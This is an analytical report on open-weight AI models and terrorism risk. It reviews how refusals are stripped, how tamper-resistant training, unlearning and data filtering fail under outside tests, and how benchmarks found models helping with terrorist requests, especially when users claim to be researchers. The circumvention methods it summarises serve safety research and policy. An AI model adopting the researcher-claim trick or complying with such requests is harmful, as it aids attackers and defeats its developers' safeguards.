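The safety gap is the difference between the stripped model's score and the original's. Among the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest, with 1 billion weights, to about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. If stripped copies of both answered 95% of dangerous requests, the small one would score 0.52 and the large one 0.81. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, because they refused nearly all dangerous requests. The gap therefore grows with model size, but testing only the original models would barely reveal it.

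The same pattern appeared in the Qwen models. It plausibly holds more widely, since larger models generally have more knowledge, but two families are a small sample and the score is crude. Random guessing would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right, so even a model with no relevant knowledge would score 0.24 if it answered 95% of dangerous requests. The largest Llama model's accuracy above chance was about twice the smallest's, a steeper increase than the raw scores suggest. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their score could also overstate the danger, because a model that picks the right option in a harmless question may still fail to give usable instructions.

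### What a stripped model may lose

Dombrowski and colleagues found that copies fine-tuned to remove refusals generally scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals on harmless trivia questions, although the loss shrank as models got larger. Multiple-choice tests had shown no such loss. Other copies with refusals removed lost little or no quality, so a government would be unwise to count on poor answers as a safeguard.

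Removing refusals can also change a model's behaviour in ways that a test of general ability would not detect. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested two models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, against copies stripped of refusals. Each predicted whether 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall over 18 separate weeks. The originals never refused this task, so any difference was a side effect. Given the same evidence, the stripped copies predicted a rise more often, by 12 percentage points for Google's model and 7 for Alibaba's. They also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions, though Fafuła treats that result as exploratory. None of the models had any real skill at the task.

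A model that expresses less doubt could be a worse guide for a novice and more encouraging to someone hesitating over an attack. These are guesses from an experiment on share prices, and both copies with refusals removed came from the same supplier.

### The largest and newest models

Large models are still harder to alter because they require more resources. Dombrowski and colleagues' eight high-end chips were not enough to alter the 405-billion-weight Llama model in their usual way. They needed a separate arrangement and managed only one of the two kinds of alteration they had applied to the smaller models. Today's largest open-weight models are more than twice that size, and Tse and colleagues note that altering them takes expertise as well as computing power. However, researchers have already reported removing refusals from Kimi K2, an older Moonshot AI model with a trillion weights.

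Most of the detailed figures come from models that are now two or more generations old, and developers have published little to replace them. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues looked for evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed, and found none. Meta had reported evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not its methods or results. OpenAI was an exception: it carried out worst-case testing of gpt-oss that August and reported that the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such testing as necessary for open-weight models. No major developer is known to have published such a test for its newest open-weight release.

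## Experiments on safeguards meant to survive alteration

Ordinary refusal training is easy to remove, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive changes to the weights. Tamper-resistant training protects the refusals, while unlearning and data filtering target dangerous knowledge. Filtering has had the best results so far, though mostly in small models. It has also worked only for specialised science, which is a small part of what terrorists might want from a model.

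### How researchers measure resistance

Researchers usually test a safeguard by training the protected model on harmful material and measuring how many steps or tokens of training it takes to defeat the safeguard. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a batch of examples, and a token is a word fragment.

How well a safeguard appears to hold up depends heavily on how hard the tester tries to break it. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing a defence often report that it resists thousands of training examples or more, but that the best defences last only several hundred training steps when outsiders test them.

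In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, through the same nine kinds of alteration. For each model and each kind of alteration, they searched for the version that gave the most harmful answers while losing no more than 10% of the model's score on a general-knowledge test. They set this limit because a badly damaged model can agree to everything and still be useless. Without the limit, one model's most "harmful" version scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59% before alteration.

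Researchers rated answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. All 21 models could be made to score above 0.74. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar or worse results, so size doesn't seem to protect a model.

The same experiments show how a weak test can make a defence look stronger than it is. A tuned version of a method called Booster reduced one Alibaba model's score after a deliberately mild attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but none of the tuned defences kept the score below 0.82 under a full-strength attack. Tse and colleagues warn that weak evaluations can lead reviewers to overrate a safeguard's durability, and they want developers to state wider uncertainty when estimating the risk of an open release. One newer test, *TamperTest*, checks a model throughout the hostile training, not only before and after.

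### Tamper-resistant training

The best-known method is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The developer simulates an attacker's training, measures how harmful the model has become, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Repeated many times, this should lead to weights from which further training cannot easily reach harmful behaviour. A second term protects ordinary ability:

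quantity to minimise = harmfulness after simulated attacks + λ × damage on harmless text

The number λ determines how much safety the developer will give up to keep the model useful.

A later method, SEAM, is meant to make an attack backfire. Training moves a model's weights in the direction that improves its answers to the training examples. SEAM shapes the model so that the direction that improves harmful answers is roughly opposite to the one that improves harmless answers. Training the model to help with weapons should therefore make it worse at everything.

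TAR's developers tested it against 28 simulated attackers and reported that it withstood hundreds of training steps and preserved harmless abilities. Outside tests have been less favourable. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered a Llama 3 model's worst score by 0.12, one of the better results among the defences they tried. But the protected model scored only about 18% on the general-knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Two other defences reduced Llama models to 7–9% on the test and still failed to prevent most of the harm.

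TAR and SEAM were also both designed on the assumption that the attacker will train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two simple methods that involve no training. Across several models and sets of requests, these methods raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The table gives their results for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on one set of requests, using the more effective method.

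| Safeguard | Harmful requests answered, as released | After alteration without training | General-knowledge score, as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% | 68% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47% |

SEAM's failure makes sense because its trap depends on further training, and this attack involves none. TAR did better here, but it lowered the model's general-knowledge score by 21 points, and the altered TAR model answered 62% of another set of requests. These figures favor the attacker, because a request counted as answered if any one of up to 96 altered versions answered it. But a small, well-chosen selection of versions answered nearly as many.

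Kuo and colleagues then trained models to resist this kind of alteration. In a small Google model, the share of harmful requests answered after alteration fell from 93% to 49%, but the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. They attribute the remaining weakness to the harmful knowledge still in the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that surviving hostile training is an incomplete test, because someone running a model privately may not need to train it.

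Such methods may make misuse more troublesome, but they are a poor reason to publish a model that would be dangerous without them.

### Unlearning

Unlearning targets the dangerous knowledge itself. In one common method, RMU, the developer trains the model so that its internal activity moves toward a random pattern when it processes text on the dangerous subject, but stays the same on other text. Circuit breaking is similar, but it pushes the activity produced by dangerous text away from its original pattern, so that the rest of the network can't use the information in it.

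Circuit breaking can make a model do badly on questions about a subject without removing its knowledge of that subject. The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied circuit breaking to a model and then trained it further on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology. The model quickly regained its ability to answer questions about biological threats. The articles could not have taught it that material, so the knowledge must have been there all along.

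This fits the earlier finding that fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten unrelated examples were enough, and conclude that unlearning techniques obscure hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They add that even successful unlearning may not be enough if a model learns well from its prompt, because a user can supply the missing information there.

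Unlearning could still help a closed provider, whose customers cannot alter the weights. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking only slightly reduced the models' general ability, and it worked about as well as data filtering before anyone altered the models.

### The *Deep Ignorance* study

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the British AISI and Oxford, tested whether a model trained without text about biological threats would be harder to turn to harmful use. This required training models from scratch, which few safety researchers can afford. Their models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, followed by 50 billion tokens richer in instructional and specialist material.

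They designed a two-stage filter. The first stage checked every document against a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that another model had drawn up from about 24,000 scientific documents related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, nearly 92% of the general text, went straight into the training data, which left little for the more computationally intensive second stage. In that stage, a small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, separated flagged text about the dangerous subject from text that merely shared some of its vocabulary. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

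The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, or 8.4% of documents in the general text and 9.4% in the final portion. A milder version used the classifier on the final portion and removed about 5% of it. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so many harmless documents were also lost.

The standard test of the models' knowledge is a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Someone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% right. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not appear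 to fall overall.

The researchers then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as much as with methods applied after pre-training. They also withstood training on harmless encyclopedia text, which had undone circuit breaking. The comparison did not include TAR, which O'Brien and colleagues considered too resource-intensive and delicate to use.

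Filtering the training data failed when the prompt supplied the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract. Circuit breaking helped by interfering with the model's use of such text, and a model with both protections resisted a wider range of attacks than a model with only one. But no combination stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

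How serious this is depends on what the user already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give the model the right document could also read it, so the model may add little. That is fair if the user only wants a fact from the page, but the model could help more if the user cannot understand the page or doesn't know which of several hundred papers matters. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web for specialist answers better than novices do, and suspect that a model ignorant of a field would also search it badly. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this in large models. They list defences that survive both tampering and supplied text as an unsolved problem.

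The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They used a model to rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and added the altered versions to the final stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing.

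The claim that filtering did not reduce ordinary ability rests, for harmless biology, on a test of high-school and college questions. The researchers left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the dangerous material. So the study doesn't measure how much virologists and vaccine developers would lose, though they are the people most likely to be affected.

The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version got half of the public questions right, and did not turn them into chatbots. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need more extensive filtering.

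### How durable is filtering?

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found the filtering they tried ineffective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more favourable impression because it mentions gpt-oss's safeguards alongside the model's results in worst-case testing. Both accounts can be right, because a model that isn't capable enough can stay below OpenAI's thresholds whether or not filtering had any effect.

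It is hard to say why one filter worked and the other didn't. Casper and colleagues think implementation details matter, but developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how much computation they used to remove it. Mistakes are also expensive, because a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, provide the newest measurements, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. In a stronger version, they also followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made medical text less probable. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered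 model.

| Method | Smallest model (113 million weights) | Largest model (1.03 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million |
| Filtering plus unlearning (RMU) | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual words instead | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering plus suppression during pre-training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, an attack took about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, and suppression barely changed how well the model predicted general text. Performance on biology questions, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep, fell somewhat more than under filtering alone, but far less than performance on medical questions. Suppression's advantage grew with model size, which is promising because most safeguards in the other experiments showed no such trend.

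The absolute numbers are tiny, however. These models were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, or some 20 billion for the largest, and 2 million tokens is about a ten-thousandth of that. Filtering alone lasted for only 100,000 tokens, which seems hard to reconcile with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The results probably differ partly because the experiments measured different things. A model may learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer difficult questions about their content. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered comparison models were also small and had learned less, so the filtered models had less to learn to match them. A claim that a safeguard "resists" some number of tokens is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

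*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examined models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Filtering the pretraining data made a 3-billion-weight model clearly worse at tasks involving viruses. After the researchers trained it on the withheld data, they found no measurable difference between it and an unfiltered model. This is about what one would expect, because filtering leaves a gap in what a model knows, and someone with the missing data and enough computing power can fill it.

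O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle. The documents and tests they used cost over $200,000 to produce, even though the material was fairly harmless. They estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help, but they did not study how good the data would have to be.

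This could be a real barrier for a small terrorist group, because a group that can assemble an accurate training set on a pathogen probably has much of the expertise it wanted from the model. But as with stripped refusals, the barrier is weaker if someone more capable does the work and publishes the result.

Tse and colleagues still rank filtering among the most durable defences, and the evidence supports this ranking. They also describe a newer idea, in which the developer confines selected abilities to separate modules during pre-training and withholds those modules from the public release. This would let the developer keep a full version for vetted users, but researchers have demonstrated it only at small scale.

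### Which terrorist uses could a developer filter out?

Filtering works best on knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the training text. The details of how a particular virus spreads between mammals appear in a limited number of papers, and a model not trained on those papers is unlikely to work out the details from the rest of its training text. Bengio and colleagues similarly find that filtering seems more effective against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

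Biological weapons are therefore the most promising case. Chemical weapons plausibly come next, since they also require specialised knowledge, but the main experiments used biology and medicine, and their results may not carry over unchanged. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that filtering works for whole scientific fields but less well for narrow topics within them. A developer may therefore have to filter out much legitimate chemistry to remove a few dangerous compounds. It is also uncertain whether a capable model could reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from harmless fragments.

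Information about simple explosives looks harder to filter. The chemistry is elementary and appears in textbooks, news reports, court records and fiction, so a filter would have to catch much more text, scattered across many sources. No experiment described here tested this. The question matters because a filter that covered only pathogens would do nothing about the guns and bombs used in most attacks.

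Malicious code is a different problem because the knowledge needed to break into a computer is largely the same as the knowledge needed to defend it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question. Developers also have a commercial reason not to filter too heavily, since customers pay for models that program well.

Filtering training data cannot realistically remove a model's ability to persuade, translate or plan. A model learns to persuade from advertisements, sermons, political speeches and ordinary arguments. Even if a developer removed every extremist tract from the data, the model could still write a new one for a user who described the ideology and supplied a few samples. The text that teaches it to translate a hospital leaflet also teaches it to translate a recruitment leaflet. Planning an attack, like planning a wedding, requires putting tasks in order, estimating times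 and thinking about what might go wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had pre-trained on data filtered to remove toxic language. These models did not consistently resist hostile training better than unfiltered models, and some were easier to manipulate. A few examples in the prompt could also bring out the unwanted behaviour. One proposed reason is that a model needs some exposure to harmful behaviour to recognise and refuse it. If so, removing extremist material from the training data could also make a model worse at moderating such material.

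Research on targets is perhaps the clearest case where filtering cannot help. Details such as opening hours, floor plans and parade dates change, and a user would normally get them from a search tool or paste them into the prompt. The model only needs to read and summarise them, and the open-book test showed that filtered models can do that even for the subject filtered out of their training data.

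Timing also limits the benefit, because filtering has to happen before training. It helps only with models that would otherwise contain more dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered ones people have already downloaded. Like any restriction on release, it also depends on what other developers publish. Filtering could still be very valuable for biology, where future models may be much more capable than today's, and it uses less than 1% of the training computation.

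## Tests of how models answer terrorist requests

Data filtering may improve future models, but refusal training is the main safeguard inside the weights of most models in use today. Until 2026 there was little public evidence of how well it holds up against requests about terrorism. According to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 lists extremism among the forbidden content the company tests for. Anthropic's documents for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention extremism as a scenario in red teaming, where testers play hostile users. Neither company defines extremism in these documents, and Google's document for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar passage.

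Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, built the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark because it thought developers and governments were testing for terrorism risks as a by-product of cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to compare models. The group published a pilot in July 2026 and ran a much larger second round in October.

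### The July pilot

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release of July 1, gives the main results of a pilot covering 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. They ranged from small models with 7 billion weights to large flagships, and two were stripped copies that third parties had made and posted online. The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers. They asked each question once, with no follow-up, no second attempt after a refusal and no special wording to get around safeguards. Each request had three versions, in which the user declared a harmful purpose, gave no purpose or claimed to be a researcher.

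The models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of answers opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content. A grader who read only the first sentence would have counted those as refusals and reported a refusal rate of 72%. Around a third of all answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. That leaves roughly one answer in ten that neither refused outright nor helped much.

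The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that some models fully refused almost 90% of requests, while one leading product fully refused fewer than 50%. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The two stripped copies and two Mistral models ranked last.

Refusal rates also varied widely by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection and about using AI agents to plan or act. Tech Against Terrorism suggests that developers trained refusals on the most recognisable threats. The weakness on firearms is worrying because guns are among the weapons terrorists use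 most. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, found a similar weakness in September 2025, when it tested 17 open-weight models and two closed ones. Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025) reports that a request about untraceable guns and silencers produced dangerous content 68% of the time.

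However, the pilot's figures for single subjects rest on few questions. The 27 models gave some 2,500 answers, or about 93 per model, which works out to 31 requests in three versions each. The testers spread these requests over 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse they had catalogued, so most kinds can have had only one or two. An odd choice of wording could therefore change a subject's figure considerably.

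Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, since a real user could rephrase a question or lead up to it gradually. That is fair for any one model, but less clear for the overall averages, which also depend on which models and subjects the testers chose, and which give a little-used model the same weight as ChatGPT. All the questions were in English, so the pilot did not test how the same models answer in Arabic or Urdu. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that the organisation is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation to test models in longer, simulated conversations where there is a risk of radicalisation.

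### The comparison with web search

A common objection to tests like this is that the information is already on the internet. In the ADL's test, the models gave addresses that could help someone choose a target and find a weapon in 44% of cases, but an ordinary map search would supply the same ones.

For the pilot, Tech Against Terrorism had an AI agent run web searches equivalent to each request. The testers gathered what a competent person could have found in a comparable time and graded how far the model's answer went beyond it. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects, they also considered accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer does not help an attacker.

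Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on those subjects that went beyond public sources. Nine gave at least one that was detailed, technically accurate and usable. Only two of the 27 were stripped copies, so at least seven of those nine were intact models.

This test is better than counting answers, but the result depends on how well the agent searched. A poor search makes the model's answer look more valuable than it is, and an expert would probably find more than the agent did. "At least one" is also a low threshold across several dozen questions, though for some subjects one answer may be enough.

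Tech Against Terrorism calls the difference between the two texts "uplift". This is narrower than the term's usual meaning, which is what a person can actually do with a model's help. The test also assumes a baseline of search engines without chatbots, so it can't isolate the marginal risk of a new open-weight release. To do that, the testers would need to compare the new model's answers with those of models already available.

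### Refusal rates and severity

Tech Against Terrorism scores refusals by the severity of the subject, because two models that refuse equally often can pose very different dangers if one answers trivial questions and the other answers the most serious ones.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. The 20 on the most dangerous subjects each have a weight of 5, and the other 80 each have a weight of 1, so the total weight is 180.

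score = 100 × weight of the questions refused ÷ total weight

| | Questions refused | Questions failed | Weight refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 5 heavy | 155 | 86 |
| Model B | 90 | 10 light | 170 | 94 |

Model A refuses more often than model B but gets the lower score because of how the questions are weighted. Model A loses points on five heavy questions and model B on ten light ones, so A scores lower whenever a heavy question counts for more than two light ones.

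Those weights are a matter of judgement, because no experiment can settle how much worse one kind of help is than another. Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is as well as how severe it would be. A score weighted towards mass-casualty subjects could make a model look safe even if it readily helped with the simpler attacks that terrorists carry out more often. People who use the scores would benefit from looking at the results for each subject too.

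### The October round

The second round was far larger. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that Tech Against Terrorism put 627 questions to 162 models and ranked 134 of them. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, a Spanish-language summary of WIRED's reporting, describes more than 200 requests, each in three versions. If there were 209 requests, that would make 627 questions. In one version the user openly declared a terrorist purpose, in another the request was part of a covert operation, and in the third the user claimed to be a safety researcher.

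According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if its severity-weighted score was below 90 out of 100. In the invented example, model A would fail on its score alone. Model B's score would be high enough to pass, but it would still fail if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject.

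Of the 134 ranked models, 81 failed. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that another 51 avoided failing but gave some useful advice. Two passed provisionally, both developed by Anthropic, according to LBC. LBC also reports that 41 models gave four or more answers that a terrorist could use without further information, and that 24 gave a complete answer to a user who had just declared a terrorist purpose.

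Falcon3-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had high scores, 99 and 97, but neither can have been one of the two models that passed.

The rule also makes failure more likely on longer tests. Suppose another invented model refuses 99.5% of mass-casualty questions on average and answers the rest completely. On a test of 200 such questions, it would fail about 63% of the time if its slips were independent. A strict rule makes sense where one good answer could contribute to many deaths. But "three in five failed" doesn't mean that three in five models usually help terrorists, and a model near the boundary could pass one day and fail the next.

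The grading is hard to check because the 134 ranked models would have produced about 84,000 answers. Adam Hadley, Tech Against Terrorism's founder and director, told CBS News that the benchmark could be done for $500, which suggests that software did most of the grading, unless he was leaving out staff time. It would be useful to know how often outside experts would agree with the grades on a sample of the answers. Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, read the report for WIRED and called some of the failures astonishing, but his comment doesn't count as a second grading. The companies also had little time to check the results, since Tech Against Terrorism sent them its findings on October 8, the day before publication.

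The group also advocates independent testing and tighter handling of models stripped of their safeguards, and it offers its own expertise to developers. It chose the questions, scoring weights and pass mark by which models now look unsafe. However, it says it does not want to end open-weight release, and it reported that open-weight models with their safeguards intact did about as well as closed ones, which weakens the case for ending it.

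### How much the stated purpose matters

In both rounds, models were far more willing to help a user who claimed to be doing research, although the technical content of the request was the same. The published figures cover different groups of models. The pilot figures appear to pool all 27 models. For October, The National gives percentages without saying which models they cover. The French magazine Entrevue attributes the lower percentage to the best-known commercial models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CBS News gives a separate comparison for open-weight models, without percentages.

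| Models covered | Declared terrorist | Claimed researcher | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: all 27, two of them stripped | 17% | 42% | 2.5 times |
| October: best-known commercial models, according to Entrevue | 1.9% | 16.9% | 8.9 times |
| October: open-weight models, according to CBS News | – | – | more than 7 to 8 times |

Entrevue is a weak source for the second row, but the 1.9% is very unlikely to be an average that includes the stripped models. The second round tested 13 of them. If all 13 were among the 134 models and answered nearly every request, they alone would raise the average above 9%.

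The two stripped copies probably obscure the pilot's comparison in the same way. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests overall. If they did so regardless of the user's stated purpose, and every model received the same number of questions, then compliance among the other 25 models rose about 3.5-fold, from about 11% to 38%.

The multiple is larger in October mainly because the starting rate was so low. The gap between the two purposes was smaller, at 15 percentage points compared with 25 in the pilot, so the larger multiple does not mean that the problem got worse. The drop in both rates isn't good evidence of improvement either, because the questions and models differed.

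Hadley argues that a model has not been made safe if it refuses people who say they are terrorists but answers people who say they are researchers. He is right that the figure for declared terrorists is nearly useless as a guide to real attackers, who have no reason to announce themselves. The figure for claimed researchers is closer to what a moderately careful attacker would get.

Some people who say they are researchers are telling the truth, though, and a model that ignored the stated purpose would have to either refuse them too or help everyone. The provider of a closed model can avoid this by checking who is asking, as Anthropic does for some cybersecurity work. The developer of an open-weight model cannot check anyone after release, so it has to decide beforehand how the model will treat a claim that anyone can make.

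### Intact and stripped models

The clearest result of the October round was the drop in scores when models' refusals were removed. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 intact and about 3 with its refusals removed. Tech Against Terrorism tested 13 models altered this way, and all of them failed. The intact Falcon3-7B, which scored 99, refused a request for help disguising terrorist fundraising, but a copy with its refusals removed answered at length.

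If the 13 stripped models were among the 134 ranked, then 68 of the 121 intact models (56%) also failed, so the stripped models are not the reason the overall failure rate is high.

Among intact models, openness made much less difference. CBS News reports that open-weight and closed models scored similarly in October, and the pilot had also found that openness did not separate the better models from the worse ones. The pilot's finding was weak by itself because it covered only four closed models. ENTER.CO, drawing on WIRED, says that the large companies' closed models did better on average. Both reports could be true if the difference was small, or if the large companies' models did better than other closed ones. ENTER.CO also says that some closed models refused to discuss mass-casualty attacks but failed on radicalisation, and that xAI's Grok set out a plan for spreading hostile propaganda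 through anonymous accounts.

Differences between developers seem to matter more than whether a model's weights are open. In a test that the ADL scored by its own method, two open-weight models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma-3, got 84 and 57 out of 100. A developer that publishes its weights can evidently train a model to refuse about as reliably as a closed model does.

But the same score means different things for closed and open-weight models. For a closed model, it describes roughly what an attacker will face, apart from tricks of wording and any filters or monitoring the provider adds. For an open-weight model, it describes how the model behaves if people leave the weights unchanged. A model that scores 99 may protect a teenager who asks a dangerous question on impulse, which makes a high score worthwhile. The score offers little assurance against someone who downloads a copy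 with its safeguards removed, and Hugging Face hosted over 29,000 repositories advertising such models in late September.

Meta told CBS News that Llama 3.1, which it introduced in 2024, undergoes safety evaluations and risk assessments, including simulated attacks, and that its use policy prohibits harmful or illegal uses. It also said it publishes research and guides on responsible use. The score of 97 supports Meta's account of the model as released. Neither the evaluations nor the policy does much to prevent misuse of the stripped copy, whose users can ignore the policy. According to ENTER.CO, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba did not answer WIRED's requests for comment.

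Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society, Yacine Jernite, welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many but objected to equating "abliterated" with "harmful", because refusals also block useful work. Jernite cited the July intrusion at Hugging Face, but the company investigated it with GLM-5.2, so the example supports access to open-weight models in general more than removing their refusals. The broader point still holds, because the benchmark contains only harmful questions. A model that refused everything, including a moderator's request to explain a piece of propaganda, would score 100.

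According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its test shows only whether a model supplies the requested material, not whether anyone could use it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the October report found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models, although Tech Against Terrorism separately tracks real plots that involved AI. Dombrowski and colleagues' score multiplied a model's knowledge by its willingness to answer, whereas Tech Against Terrorism's test mostly measures willingness. A stripped model with 8 billion weights can therefore do as badly on the test as a stripped model 50 times larger, although the larger one knows much more and is more likely to give correct answers.

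## Tests of dangerous capability and trials with people

A model that answers every request adds to the danger only if its answers let someone do harm they could not do before. Researchers have tested this by measuring what a model that does not refuse requests can do on its own, and by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The two methods gave different results in biology. By mid-2025 the best models outscored most experts on difficult written questions, but novices working in a laboratory gained little measurable benefit from them.

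### Worst-case testing of gpt-oss

Developers who publish weights have usually reported only how often the model refuses unsafe requests. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI instead altered the larger gpt-oss model before the company released it. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to train such a model from scratch.

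OpenAI's researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser to find answers. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

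OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The company had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so the researchers used o3 as the main comparison. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

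One biology test asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored zero as released, because it refused to answer, and beat the expert baseline of about 20% once altered. But across OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the rest. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

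Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up early or managing time badly, which practice at hacking did not fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve three-quarters of the professional-level exercises. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but so many failures on a live system would risk discovery.

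According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues therefore considered the marginal risk small, and their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

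The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, because the researchers modified only gpt-oss. They may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve, since they had limited training data and fairly simple tools. A score below o3's is reassuring only if OpenAI was right that o3 itself was below the High capability threshold. The researchers expected their conclusion to become outdated, and warned that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

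### Later releases and Kimi K3

The best open-weight models are now much more capable than gpt-oss. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cybersecurity. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo are even newer, so the gpt-oss result is no guide to the most capable models people can download today.

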